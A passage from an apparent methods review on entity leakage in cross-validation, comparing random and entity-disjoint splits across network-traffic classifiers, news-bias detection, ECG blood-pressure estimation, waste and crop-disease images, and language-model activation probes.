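The bias can also change which model looks best. In a simulation with 10 entities, Yuval and Rosset compared models with 2, 7 and 10 features, and random cross-validation ranked them in the reverse of their true order. Rabinowicz and Rosset found something similar when they trained models to predict shoppers' spending on the purchases of 100 customers and tested them on 900 others. A model that used details such as age, gender and marital status scored best in random cross-validation, but a model with only the product category predicted new customers' spending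 best. Those details probably helped to pick out individual customers in the training data.

Rabinowicz and Rosset prefer their correction to leaving out one entity at a time, which sets the number of folds and can bias the estimate when entities differ greatly in size. Hornung and colleagues place several entities in each fold, so the number of folds can be chosen. Unequal sizes are still a problem, but an entity-disjoint split needs no statistical model of how records are related. This makes it the safer default for classifiers that can recognise entities from their features.

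### When recognising the entity is part of the job

A random split is usually wrong even when a classifier only has to predict a known patient's future state, as Saeb and colleagues point out in their reply. It lets the classifier predict a patient's state on Tuesday using labelled records from Wednesday, which a doctor would not yet have. A split by time avoids this.

A random split can be right when the task is to fill gaps in the data. Rabinowicz and Rosset show that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased for a new observation of a known person at a random time within the period the data cover. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of flight recordings from small drones, also distinguishes filling gaps from forecasting. Its target is a new flight, so it tests whether access to other parts of the same recording changes the score.

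Many uses lie in between, because the entity is known but the circumstances are new. Yuval and Rosset consider a known entity on a new day, where the entity's effect carries over but the day's effect does not. A random split lets the classifier use both effects, so its score is too high even though recognising the entity is legitimate. Holding out whole days while keeping the entities in both the training and test sets fixes this.

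#### ReCon's classifiers for single web domains

In *ReCon*, Ren, Rao and colleagues (2015) deliberately built classifiers around known entities. Their system inspects a phone's network traffic and alerts its owner when an app sends personal information, such as a location or a password. Each web domain encodes such data in its own way. A field named "q" may hold the phone's hardware number in traffic to one domain and something harmless in traffic to another. ReCon therefore has a separate classifier for each combination of web domain and operating system with more than 100 labelled flows (exchanges between a phone and a server), at least one of which contains a leak. A general classifier handles the remaining domains.

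More than 95% of the 42 specialised classifiers were more accurate than a general one trained on all domains, and the accurate ones covered 91% of the flows. The specialised classifiers depend on entity-specific patterns, which is acceptable here because each one only has to work on its own domain. Ren and colleagues used random ten-fold cross-validation. This matches the use in that the web domain will be known, but it also puts flows from the same apps and recording sessions in both the training and test data, so the scores may be too high for later traffic. It also gives little evidence of how the general classifier would do on domains absent from its training data.

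Tests on other traffic give some idea of the difference. Under random cross-validation, about three quarters of the specialised classifiers missed no leaks. When Ren and colleagues ran ReCon on traffic that another analysis tool had recorded, it missed 27 of 173 leaks, or 15.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.11%. Some of these leaks may have gone to domains without a classifier of their own. ReCon missed none after they added this traffic to the training data, but that is weak evidence if they tested on the same flows. In a trial with 92 users, participants confirmed 5,351 reported leaks, rejected 39 and left 4,183 unjudged, but they could not report leaks that they never saw.

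A system like this needs a separate test for each part. Later traffic from the same web domains would test the specialised classifiers, and traffic from held-out domains would test the general one.

### Separating leakage from underfitting

Little's underfitting objection can mean two things. One is that the classifier has not been trained on the held-out person's records. This is not a flaw in the test when the classifier will be used on new people, because it won't have been trained on their records either. The other is that the classifiers in cross-validation are trained on fewer people than the final classifier, which makes the entity-disjoint score slightly too low.

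The smartphone experiment of Saeb and colleagues suggests that the second effect can be small. Training on 29 people instead of 15 lowered the error from 9% to about 7%. A final classifier would train on all 30, and one more person is unlikely to explain much of the remaining five-point difference from the random split.

A more direct check is to train one classifier and test it twice. The researcher sets some entities aside and trains on part of the records of the others. The first test uses the remaining records of the entities seen in training, and the second uses the entities set aside. Both scores come from the same classifier, so a difference in training data cannot explain the gap between them.

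Saeb and colleagues did this in their simulation. The classifiers from the random split had trained on records from nearly everyone in the dataset, yet they did far worse on the 10 further people than on new records of people in the training data. Underfitting caused by missing people therefore can't explain the gap in that simulation. The celebrity experiment of Yuval and Rosset has the same design, testing on held-back photographs of the 100 people used in training and on photographs of 900 new people.

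Adding a classifier trained under an entity-disjoint split makes it possible to divide up the split gap. Let R be the first classifier's accuracy on new records of known entities and N its accuracy on new entities. Let E be the accuracy under the entity-disjoint split. Then

R − E = (R − N) + (N − E).

The split gap combines the advantage of knowing the entities with the loss from training on fewer of them. Suppose a researcher sets aside 40 of 200 web domains and trains a phishing classifier on four fifths of the pages from the other 160. It scores 98% on the remaining pages from those 160 domains and 60% on pages from the 40 new ones. A second classifier, trained on only 128 of the 160 domains, scores 58% on the other 32. The split gap is 40 points (98 − 58), of which 38 (98 − 60) come from familiarity with the domains and 2 (60 − 58) from training on fewer domains. With so few test domains,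 chance could easily account for the 2 points, but not for the 38.

The researcher has to choose the set-aside entities at random. If they all come from a later year or another country, R − N also includes the effect of that change. The comparison can't distinguish label lookup from entity-specific patterns, since both help only with known entities. It also doesn't detect Little's age confound. If the patients are older than the healthy people throughout the study, a classifier that detects age will do equally well on both test sets, and only a test with patients and healthy people of similar ages would expose the confound.

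## Experiments on network traffic: changing the split, the overlap and the identifiers

A record of network traffic belongs to several entities, such as a particular server, phone and recording session. Holding out one of these can leave the other two in both the training and test data. In experiments published since 2025, researchers have compared many splits of the same traffic, varied the overlap directly, and hidden the identifiers to see whether that can replace a better split.

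Computers send data in small blocks called packets. Each packet starts with a header containing the IP addresses of the sending and receiving machines and two port numbers, which identify the programs at either end. A flow is the series of packets that two programs exchange over one connection, so all its packets share the same two addresses and ports. A capture is a file of the packets recorded in one session, and usually contains many flows.

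Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so network operators can't read its content. They can still see the headers and the sizes and timing of the packets, which they can use to infer which app or website a flow belongs to, for example to give video calls priority. Researchers routinely report accuracies of 95 to 99% for classifiers that use this information.

### One model under several splits

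Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained the same neural network on two public datasets and changed only the split. The network received the sizes, directions and timing of each flow's packets, but no addresses, ports or capture names.

One dataset, 5G Traffic, consists of 75 captures from a commercial mobile network, each containing the traffic of a single app. The 15 apps fall into six categories, such as live streaming and video conferencing, and the classifier has to name the category. The other dataset, CESNET-QUIC22, contains four weeks of traffic between many users and many servers on a national research network, all of it in an encrypted protocol called QUIC. Sharma and colleagues sampled 201,600 flows from it, spread evenly over 18 categories. The table gives the classifier's macro-F1 on both datasets.

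| What the split keeps together | 5G Traffic | CESNET-QUIC22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of flows) | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| Captures (5G) or days (CESNET) | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| Earlier flows for training, later ones for testing | about 0.4 | 0.781 |
| Servers | 0.637 | 0.588 |
| Users' machines | not tested | 0.779 |

On 5G Traffic, holding out whole captures lowers the score by 0.43. On CESNET-QUIC22, holding out servers lowers it by 0.19, while holding out days, later flows or users' machines makes no measurable difference. The results are similar for AppScanner, a 2016 method that feeds summary statistics of packet sizes to a random forest. Its score drops from 0.996 to 0.640 when whole captures are held out, and from 0.768 to 0.566 when CESNET servers are held out.

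The two datasets differ in which entities have records that share a label. Each 5G capture contains only one app, so a classifier can infer the category by recognising the capture. A day of CESNET traffic contains all 18 categories, and one person uses many services, so recognising the day or the user barely helps to predict the label. Recognising a server helps more, because a server usually belongs to one service. About a third of the 48,072 users' addresses appear on more than one day, so the split by day left some users in both training and test data, but this overlap was harmless.

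Sharma and colleagues ran each split eight times and report a p-value of 0.008 for both large drops. That is the smallest value their test can give with eight pairs of runs, so the score fell in every pair. The p-value doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different set of 75 captures.

### Trees that see a single identifier

Sharma and colleagues trained decision trees on one identifier each to find out which entities predict the label. This is an identity-only baseline, a control also used in medical research. On 5G Traffic under a random split, a tree given only the server's address has a macro-F1 of 0.999, and one given only the capture identifier has 0.983. A classifier could therefore match the best published results without learning anything about how apps behave.

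When whole captures are held out, the capture tree drops to 0.000. This confirms that the split worked as intended but adds no evidence about the data, because a tree can't look up a capture it has never seen. The server tree is more informative. It still scores 0.765 on new captures, above the neural network's 0.567 and far above the 0.056 from always guessing the most common category. Evidently the apps contact many of the same servers in different recordings.

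On CESNET-QUIC22, the server tree scores 0.772 under a random split and 0.026 on new servers. Another tree uses the SNI, the website name that a browser usually sends unencrypted when it opens a connection. That tree scores 0.967, because the dataset's publishers derived the labels from these names, and it still scores 0.791 on new servers.

Sharma and colleagues propose using these trees to choose a split. Before reporting any result, researchers should train a tree on each available identifier under each candidate split, then adopt the split under which all the trees do little better than guessing the most common class. If no split passes, they argue, the dataset cannot support the claim. They say this rule selects a split by capture or by time for 5G Traffic and a split by server for CESNET-QUIC22.

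Their own results don't satisfy the rule, however. The server tree scores 0.765 on new captures, and the SNI tree scores 0.791 on new servers. Taken literally, the rule would disqualify both datasets, which seems too strict. A video app will probably contact many of the same servers next week, so an operator may want the classifier to recognise them, just as ReCon's specialised classifiers rely on known web domains. Training the trees takes little compute and shows which identifiers still predict the label after a split, and so which entities to consider holding out. Whether the classifier should use an identifier depends on where it will run.

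### New recordings or new apps?

The 0.567 on 5G Traffic reflects the effect of new apps as well as new recordings. Several apps have only one or two captures, so holding out a capture can remove an app from the training data. In one of the splits, every flow from the game Roblox is in the test set, and the training set's only example of the "metaverse" category is a different app, Zepeto. Six of the 15 apps have no test flows. Sharma and colleagues describe the score as a hybrid of new sessions and new apps.

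The split gap also depends on the model. On the same split by capture, gradient-boosted trees (a method that adds up many small decision trees) score 0.849 from 13 summary statistics of each flow. Sharma and colleagues don't give this method's score under a random split, but even a perfect score would make its split gap only 0.15. The drop of 0.43 therefore doesn't show how much leakage inflates results on this dataset in general.

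Some leakage may also remain, which would make the 0.567 too high. Different captures of one app come from the same device and the same mobile network, so the test is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on another phone and network.

The new servers in CESNET-QUIC22 raise a similar doubt. The SNI tree's score drops by 0.18 when servers are held out, which suggests that some test flows go to websites with no flows in the training data. Part of the neural network's drop of 0.19 may come from these new websites rather than from new servers for websites it has already seen. An operator who keeps monitoring the same network, where most servers stay the same, should probably expect a score close to 0.78. For traffic to new servers, an operator should expect a score nearer 0.59.

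### Training the network to forget the capture

The network scores 0.992 on 5G Traffic without seeing any identifier, so packet sizes and timing must be enough to recognise a recording. Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent this with adversarial training. Their network condenses each flow into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and predicts the category from it. They added a second output that learns to predict an unwanted property from the embedding, while training adjusts the rest of the network to make this prediction worse. If the method works, the embedding should contain information about the category but not about the unwanted property.

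To check, Sharma and colleagues froze the embedding and trained new classifiers to predict the capture from it. These were 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common capture. Classifiers trained on the raw flow features beat that baseline by 28 points, so adversarial training had removed no information about the capture. When they varied the weight of the adversarial part from 0.01 to 2.0, the advantage of the classifiers trained on the embedding stayed between 29 and 33 points.

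On CESNET-QUIC22, where the unwanted property was the week of recording, the advantage was almost exactly zero. The raw features, used as a control, didn't reveal the week either, so there had been nothing to remove. Without this control, the result would have looked like a complete success.

The 5G data are a hard case for adversarial training because every capture contains a single app, so an embedding that separates the categories must also narrow down which capture a record came from. The method might do better on data in which each entity has records of every class, but this experiment doesn't test that.

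### Varying the overlap directly

Changing the split also changes the training data and the difficulty of the test set, so *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied the overlap itself.

The experiments used three standard benchmarks. ISCXVPN contains traffic from common apps, with and without a VPN (a service that sends traffic through an extra encrypted connection). USTC-TFC contains ten ordinary apps and ten kinds of malware, and CSTNET-TLS 1.3 contains visits to 120 websites. The experiments compared a linear classifier, which reads the header fields as text, with three neural networks, ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba, which read raw packet bytes and are pretrained on unlabelled traffic.

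In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses (the addresses of the machines that sent the packets) that appeared in both training and test data. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33.3 points for the linear classifier and 32.1 points for ET-BERT. When they hid the hardware addresses, packet numbers, IP addresses and ports and retrained the classifiers, the same increase in overlap added only about 8 points.

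Hiding the identifiers therefore removed about three quarters of the benefit of overlap. The remaining 8 points must come from other features that packets from one machine share, such as other header fields or the behaviour of its software.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues varied how many packets they kept from each flow, and compared a random split of packets with a split that keeps flows whole. With one packet per flow, the difference in accuracy was close to zero. This is expected, because a flow with only one packet can't appear in both training and test data, and it helps confirm that the two splits don't differ in some other way. With all packets included, the gap grew to 17.8 points on ISCXVPN and 4.3 on USTC-TFC. The gap is probably smaller on USTC-TFC because the task is easier.

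#### New machines instead of new flows

Even when each flow is kept whole, many flows from the same machine can appear in both the training and test data. Yu and colleagues therefore also held out initiators, the machines that open the connections. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

| Classifier | ISCXVPN, random split of whole flows | ISCXVPN, new initiators | USTC-TFC, random split of whole flows | USTC-TFC, new initiators |
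|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |

On ISCXVPN, YaTC scores 55 points lower when the test machines don't appear in the training data, even though the random split had already kept each flow entirely in either the training or the test set. Its lead over the linear classifier shrinks from 28 points to 4, so most of the apparent benefit of a large pretrained network disappears on this benchmark.

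As with the 5G captures, part of the drop may have another cause. If one machine produced most of an app's traffic, holding out that machine also removes most of the app's training examples. Yu and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of testing on an unfamiliar machine. To do so, they would need to test one trained classifier on both familiar and new machines.

### Why hiding a field only at test time misleads

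A common test of whether a classifier relies on addresses is to train it normally, replace the addresses in the test data with zeros, and measure how far the score falls. This removes the information in the addresses, but it also gives the classifier inputs unlike any it was trained on. The zeros may therefore cause wrong answers even if the rest of the packet contains enough information to classify it.

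Training a second classifier on data with the same field hidden removes the mismatch. Yu and colleagues did this for IP addresses, and two other studies made the same comparison for different fields. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, an earlier audit of the same three benchmarks, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) hid the sequence numbers and timestamps that TCP, a common transport protocol, adds to packets. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) hid ports and sequence numbers from a convolutional network (a kind of neural network common in image recognition) that had never seen IP addresses. All figures are macro-F1 in per cent.

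| Study | Classifier and benchmark | Hidden fields | Nothing extra hidden | Hidden at test only | Hidden in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | YaTC, USTC-TFC | IP addresses | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | NetMamba, USTC-TFC | IP addresses | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | IP addresses | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | Sequence numbers, timestamps | 96.8 | 15.4 | 48.2 |
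| Cherepanov and colleagues | Convolutional network, ISCXVPN | Ports, sequence numbers | 93.7 | 45.9 | 91.2 |

YaTC and NetMamba lose 11 to 13 points when addresses are removed only from the test data. Retraining without addresses recovers the whole loss, so these networks can do just as well from the other bytes. ET-BERT loses 78 points and recovers only 31 of them after retraining. Yu and colleagues note that the remaining loss could come from the missing information, from a poor fit between the altered packets and what ET-BERT learned in pretraining, or from both.

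The fall to 45.9% is weak evidence for the conclusion Cherepanov and colleagues draw from it, that shortcuts account for much of their network's performance, because the score recovers to 91.2%. Their separate classifier, which uses only the ports and the sequence number and scores 93.6%, is better evidence. It shows that those fields are enough to classify well on this benchmark, but not that the network depends on them.

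A full recovery doesn't show that a classifier would work on new entities either, because the retrained classifier may be relying on another identifier. When Zhao and colleagues hid sequence numbers and timestamps in both training and test data, ET-BERT scored 48.2% under a random split of packets. When they held out whole flows instead, it scored 21.5%. Some of this difference may be due to the training data, because for the split by flow they also cut every class to the size of the smallest.

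### What hiding identifiers can and cannot replace

Many researchers hide the addresses and ports and then split the data at random. The experiments above suggest that this isn't enough, and Zhao and colleagues show why in a simple case. Under a random split of packets from the 120 websites, a random forest using all header fields was 98.9% accurate. Without IP addresses it was still 92.6% accurate, and the sequence and acknowledgement numbers became its most important features. TCP starts each connection's count at a random number and counts upwards, so packets from the same flow have similar numbers. These numbers have nothing to do with the website, but they identify the flow almost as well as an address does.

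Removing one field at a time can miss leakage when several fields identify the same flow. On ISCXVPN, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the destination port alone, and its macro-F1 fell by 48 points when they held out whole flows instead of random packets. The port was clearly a strong clue to which flow a packet came from. Yet removing it from the full set of fields and retraining lowered the score by only 0.1 points, presumably because other fields supplied the same information.

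In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) hid addresses and ports from the classifiers. Their split kept each flow entirely in training or test, but flows from the same machine could appear in both. NetMamba's accuracy on ISCXVPN fell from 88.5% to 83.1% when they replaced the hidden fields with zeros, and to 78.2% when they used random values. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, NetMamba's macro-F1 on the same benchmark fell by 49 points when the test flows came from new initiators. The two studies sampled the data differently and used different measures, but the much larger drop with new initiators suggests that most of what NetMamba learns about particular machines is not in the addresses and ports.

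#### Holding out flows leaves the server known

The opposite mistake is to hold out whole flows but leave the identifiers visible. A website's servers appear in many flows, so a classifier can still recognise the site by their addresses. When Zhao and colleagues held out whole flows, the random forest had a macro-F1 of 78.0% with IP addresses and 39.4% without. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in neural networks in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They also held out whole flows, and on CSTNET-TLS 1.3, keeping the addresses and ports raised ET-BERT's score from 60.0% to 85.2% and YaTC's from 74.4% to 92.9%.

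These identifiers are so useful because many occur with only one label. Cherepanov and colleagues found that, on average, 87% of an app's combinations of ports and protocol in ISCXVPN occur in no other app. *FlowCLIP* (2026) adds that flows can be nearly identical to one another, so even a random split of whole flows may put near copies in both training and test data.

Hiding addresses from a classifier can be almost unnecessary if the test addresses never appear in the training data. When Yu and colleagues put all packets from each source address on the same side of the split in CSTNET-TLS 1.3, the linear classifier's macro-F1 fell to 37.6% with every field visible, and hiding more fields changed it little. On ISCXVPN they split by flow instead, and hiding the fields still lowered the score from 68.4% to 60.1%.

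#### Whether a classifier should see addresses at all

Even with a suitable split, it can make sense to hide a field. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, recommend that traffic classifiers never use hardware addresses, IP addresses or ports. Networks reassign IP addresses, and many devices change their hardware address to protect their owner's privacy, so a classifier that depends on either address will fail when it changes. The researchers retrained ET-BERT and YaTC with these fields replaced by random values, on ten classes from each of two datasets. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 51% for ET-BERT and from 90% to 62% for YaTC.

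Wang and colleagues object to a blanket ban on using addresses as features, because an address can be a legitimate clue in a factory network where machines keep the same addresses for years. Theirs is the better position, provided that the test matches how the classifier will be used. Where addresses are stable, splitting the data by time and leaving the addresses visible is more appropriate.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found that 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN and 94.7% of those in USTC-TFC are not encrypted, a problem that neither masking nor splitting can fix. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier handles encrypted traffic unless researchers filter the data first. After Liu and colleagues filtered the data, only 966 flows remained in the VPN part of ISCXVPN, too few for them to use it for classifying whole flows.

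Liu and colleagues also built a new classifier, AlignTraffic, which was 90.4% accurate on CSTNET-TLS 1.3 with addresses and ports hidden and whole flows held out. To find where the information it used was located, they shuffled the bytes in parts of each flow. Shuffling the content of the first packet reduced accuracy to 61.1%, while shuffling that of the next four reduced it only to 89.0%. The first packet can contain the server's unencrypted reply to a new connection, which includes some of the server's encryption settings. AlignTraffic may have learned something typical of each website, or it may recognise individual servers by their settings. Liu and colleagues didn't hold out servers, so their test can't distinguish these possibilities.

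## Experiments in medicine, news, images and language-model probes

The entity a test should hold out is usually easier to identify in medicine (the patient), news (the publisher) and photography (the photographed object) than in network traffic. Holding it out lowers some scores by 45 points and others by less than one point.

### The same news articles with and without familiar publishers

In *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues trained classifiers to label news articles as left, centre or right. They used 34,737 articles by 73 publishers from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of individual articles. Only 3.1% of the articles have a different label from their publisher, so a classifier that recognises the publisher can label nearly every article correctly. To make publishers harder to recognise, Baly and colleagues removed the names of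 authors and publishers from the text.

Both conditions used the same test set, with 100 articles from each of 12 publishers. In one condition, the training data also included the other 5,470 articles by those publishers. In the other, it included nothing by them. BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, had a macro-F1 of 80.2% when the publishers were familiar and 35.5% when they were new. An LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of neural network, fell from 65.5% to 31.5%. On new publishers, BERT was right 36.8% of the time, less often than a program that always picks the most common class (41.7%).

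Both scores come from the same 1,200 articles, so neither the articles' difficulty nor their mix of classes can explain the difference. This makes the design cleaner than the usual comparison of two splits, in which the test set can also become harder.

Scores can depend heavily on which publishers are in the test set. In *Disentangling Structure and Style*, Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the dataset, partly because the released files differed considerably from the published description. They merged publishers that appeared under two names, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)", and tested BERT on two separate sets of 12 new publishers with equal numbers of articles per class. Averaged over 20 training runs, its macro-F1 was 41.7% on one set and 51.3% on the other. Someone making an ordinary comparison of splits could mistake a ten-point difference like this for leakage. The 35.5% reported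 by Baly and colleagues, which rests on 12 publishers, is therefore only a rough estimate for publishers in general.

In the experiment by Baly and colleagues, the training set for the condition with familiar publishers is still 17% larger and includes 15 more publishers, which the other condition used only for validation. The extra articles probably made little difference. When Hong and colleagues increased their training set from 1,000 to 21,900 articles, BERT's AUC on new publishers rose by only 0.06 on one test set and 0.04 on the other. The extra publishers may have helped more, but they are very unlikely to have added 45 points.

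Label lookup could account for the whole gap. Baly and colleagues trained BERT to name an article's publisher, and it chose correctly among the 73 publishers 80% of the time. If recognising the publisher gives the right label 97% of the time, the formula for the split gap implies that BERT would need to recognise the publishers of only about 72% of the test articles to produce the whole gap.

Baly and colleagues also tried to stop the classifier from learning publishers' styles. Adversarial training, which had removed nothing from the 5G traffic data, raised BERT's macro-F1 on new publishers from 35.5% to 43.9%. Another method, which raised it to 48.3%, first trains the network to place articles with the same leaning but different publishers closer together than articles with the same publisher but different leanings. This method needs publishers with articles of more than one leaning, and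 the 5G captures have no equivalent because each contains only one app.

Information about the publisher can be useful without causing leakage. A classifier given only the Twitter profiles of a publisher's followers scored 60.3% on new publishers, far higher than BERT scored using the articles. The link between followers and political leaning evidently holds for publishers outside the training data, unlike a link between one newspaper's style and its leaning.

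### Blood pressure from heart recordings

A person's blood pressure varies all day, unlike a publisher's leaning, which rarely changes between articles. Recognising the person can still help a great deal in estimating it, because some people have higher blood pressure than others. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps, using 124,427 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 7,412 people who used portable devices at home. Each recording has a blood pressure measurement taken within three and a half minutes.

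Mousavi and colleagues calculated 278 features of each recording, added the person's age and the time between the two measurements, and trained models based on decision trees. The table shows the correlation between estimated and measured pressure. Systolic pressure is the peak during a heartbeat, and diastolic pressure is the minimum.

| People and measurement | Random split of recordings | New people |
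|---|---|---|
| Men, systolic | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Men, diastolic | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Women, systolic | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Women, diastolic | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The predictions for new people are close to useless. For men's systolic pressure, the average error was 11.8 mmHg, compared with 12.3 mmHg from always guessing the median of the training data. Even this small advantage may come partly from age, which affects blood pressure.

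Leakage could have made the method look fit for medical use. An American standard for blood pressure devices allows a mean error of at most 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg. No model met both limits on new people. Under the random split, the model for diastolic pressure in men with a normal heart rhythm met both, with a mean error of 0.06 mmHg and a standard deviation of 7.99 mmHg. The corresponding model tested on new people had a standard deviation of 9.60 mmHg.

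The two splits also differed in how many recordings they included per person. Mousavi and colleagues used at most six per person when they held out people, but they used every recording for the random split, including 3,689 from one person. The random-split score therefore depends mostly on frequent users, whom the model had the best chance of learning to recognise. This probably widened the gap between the two scores. Applying the same cap under both splits would show by how much.

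Earlier studies reported correlations as high as 0.95 between blood pressure estimated from electrocardiograms and measured blood pressure. Mousavi and colleagues say that many of these studies were small, used few features or did not keep people in the training data out of the test data. Their experiment makes leakage a plausible explanation for some of the high correlations, but it can't show that leakage explains any particular one.

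A similar problem arises in medical imaging when one scan produces many slices. Jahan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on brain scans by Yagis and colleagues, in which putting slices from the same patient in both training and test data inflated accuracy compared with splitting the data by patient.

### Photographs of waste: pretrained and from-scratch networks

Jahan and colleagues' experiment with waste photographs shows how pretraining affects the gap. They trained 11 networks that were already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two that started from random weights. The task was to sort photographs into 23 classes, such as banana peel, plastic bottle and syringe. They report macro-F1, in per cent, under both splits for five of the networks.

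| Network | Random split | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| MobileViTv2, pretrained | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| MobileNetV3-L, from scratch | 98.2 | 79.5 |
| Small custom network, from scratch | 96.9 | 81.4 |

MobileNetV3-L was tested both pretrained and trained from scratch, so its design can't explain the difference between the two versions. The version trained from scratch is only 1.8 points behind the pretrained one under the random split, but 18.4 points behind on new objects. This would matter in a sorting plant, because the from-scratch version put 100 of the 781 photographs of medical waste in a non-medical class, while the pretrained version did this with two.

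The random-split scores come from one split with 70% of the images in training, while the scores on new objects combine five folds, each with about 80% in training. The networks tested on new objects therefore trained on more images, so a shortage of images can't explain their lower scores. However, they trained on fewer objects, which may account for part of the drop because each class has only 5 to 10 objects.

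The pretrained networks have small gaps because they made few mistakes on new objects, which left little for recognition to correct. The small gaps therefore don't show that these networks fail to recognise individual objects. The random split eliminated 100% of their shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 91% and 83% for the two networks trained from scratch. If macro-F1 is treated like accuracy in the formula for the split gap, these percentages are the recognition rates, and the pretrained networks have the highest.

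In a preliminary test, ConvNeXt-T's score on held-out objects fell from about 93% to 89% when training ran for 80 passes through the data instead of 40. Jahan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was memorising the training objects.

Pretraining does not always lead to a small gap. BERT, which is also pretrained, had a gap of 45 points on the news articles, compared with 34 for the LSTM. Pretraining on ImageNet probably gave the image networks much of what they needed to sort waste, since both tasks involve naming objects in photographs. Pretraining on general text seems to have helped BERT more with telling publishers apart than with judging political leaning.

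Jahan and colleagues reviewed 30 earlier studies on waste and found that 20 split their data by image without grouping, nine did not describe the split, and one added a test set photographed on a different day. None kept the test objects out of the training data. Their near-perfect scores may be only slightly too high where the networks were pretrained and the photographs were as easy to classify as these, but could be far too high for small networks trained from scratch, which are also common in this field.

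### Crop-disease readings that share a date

Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, examined two Korean datasets that pair crop photographs with sensor readings, such as air temperature and soil chemistry. Developers hope the readings will help a classifier diagnose plant diseases.

The first dataset has 5,767 greenhouse photographs in 25 classes, which combine the crop, the disease and its severity. Many photographs share the same series of readings, so there are only 780 different series. Of the shared series, 98.4% occur with a single disease label, so a classifier can usually identify the disease by recognising the series.

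Kang trained random forests on the readings without the photographs. Their macro-F1 was 0.885 under a random split and 0.653 when all photographs with the same series stayed on the same side of the split. Always guessing the most common class scores about 0.015, so the 0.653 looks like good evidence that the readings contain information about disease.

The 0.653 may mostly reflect the date. The photographs come from only 64 days, with an average of about 12 series per day, so a new series usually comes from a day that is also in the training data, much as new network flows often came from a known machine. Random forests given only the date and time scored 0.899 under the random split and 0.595 on new series. Kang could not remove this overlap by holding out whole dates, because four of the 25 classes were photographed on only one date. We therefore can't tell from this dataset how much of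 the 0.653 is related to the plants' environment.

A study by Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding sensor readings to an image classifier raised its macro-F1 from 0.878 to 0.904. Kang's random forests scored 0.910 from the date and time alone on the split in that study's published code. About 92% of the test images had the same readings as a training image, and almost a third were themselves in the training set. The reported improvement is therefore very weak evidence that sensor readings help diagnose disease.

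#### New dates and new farms

The second dataset has 274,000 records from 24 farms, and every class can appear on both sides of a split by date. Kang trained ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on a sample of 40,000 photographs, without sensor readings. Its macro-F1 was 0.823 under a random split, 0.762 on new dates and 0.323 on new farms.

The drop on new farms is hard to interpret because only 35% of the test photographs showed a combination of crop, plant part and disease that also occurred in training. The rest showed combinations the network had never seen, just as the traffic classifier had never seen Roblox. The split by date does not have this problem, so its six-point drop is a better measure of the effect of familiarity with particular days, but it does not measure the effect of familiarity with farms.

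Kang also tested the soil readings without holding out farms. A classifier that saw only soil chemistry was 25 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. When Kang trained and tested it within a single session, meaning one farm on one day, the advantage shrank to 4.5 points. Most of the information in the readings was therefore about which session a photograph came from. Incorrect readings can identify a session as well as correct ones, and about 16% of the pH values lie outside the scale's range of 0 to 14.

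### Probes on language models

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Developers hope to use probes to detect false answers or forbidden behaviour.

#### Detecting wrong answers about people

Tong and colleagues compared two detectors of wrong answers on their questions about scientists. Each question asks a language model to choose between two people, and the detector predicts whether the model chose correctly. The first detector is a neural network that takes the model's activations as input. The second deletes phrases from the question and records how the model's preference between the two people changes. It also uses activations, but in a heavily compressed form.

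The table gives the AUC for answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The first two rows cover only questions where a separate check had shown that the model knew the relevant facts.

| Questions and detector | Random split | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, activation probe | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| Known facts, phrase deletion | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| All questions, activation probe | 0.808 | 0.626 |
| All questions, phrase deletion | 0.819 | 0.794 |

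The detectors are almost tied under the random split, but phrase deletion is clearly better on new people. Within each set of questions, both detectors are tested on the same people and labels, so the difference must come from how the detectors work. The activations for a question about Stephen Hawking probably contain a lot of information about him, and the probe can learn whether the model tends to get questions about him right. Changes in preference after deleting phrases seem to contain less information about who the question is about.

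The exact gaps are uncertain because the random-split scores are averages over single test sets, while the scores on new people come from five-fold cross-validation. Tong and colleagues also give the probe's score on new people as 0.765 in one place and 0.730 in another, though the gap is large with either figure.

The detectors ranked in the same order on new subjects as on new people. When Tong and colleagues trained them on scientists and tested them on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, phrase deletion scored 0.931 and the activation probe 0.753. The random split had shown little of this difference.

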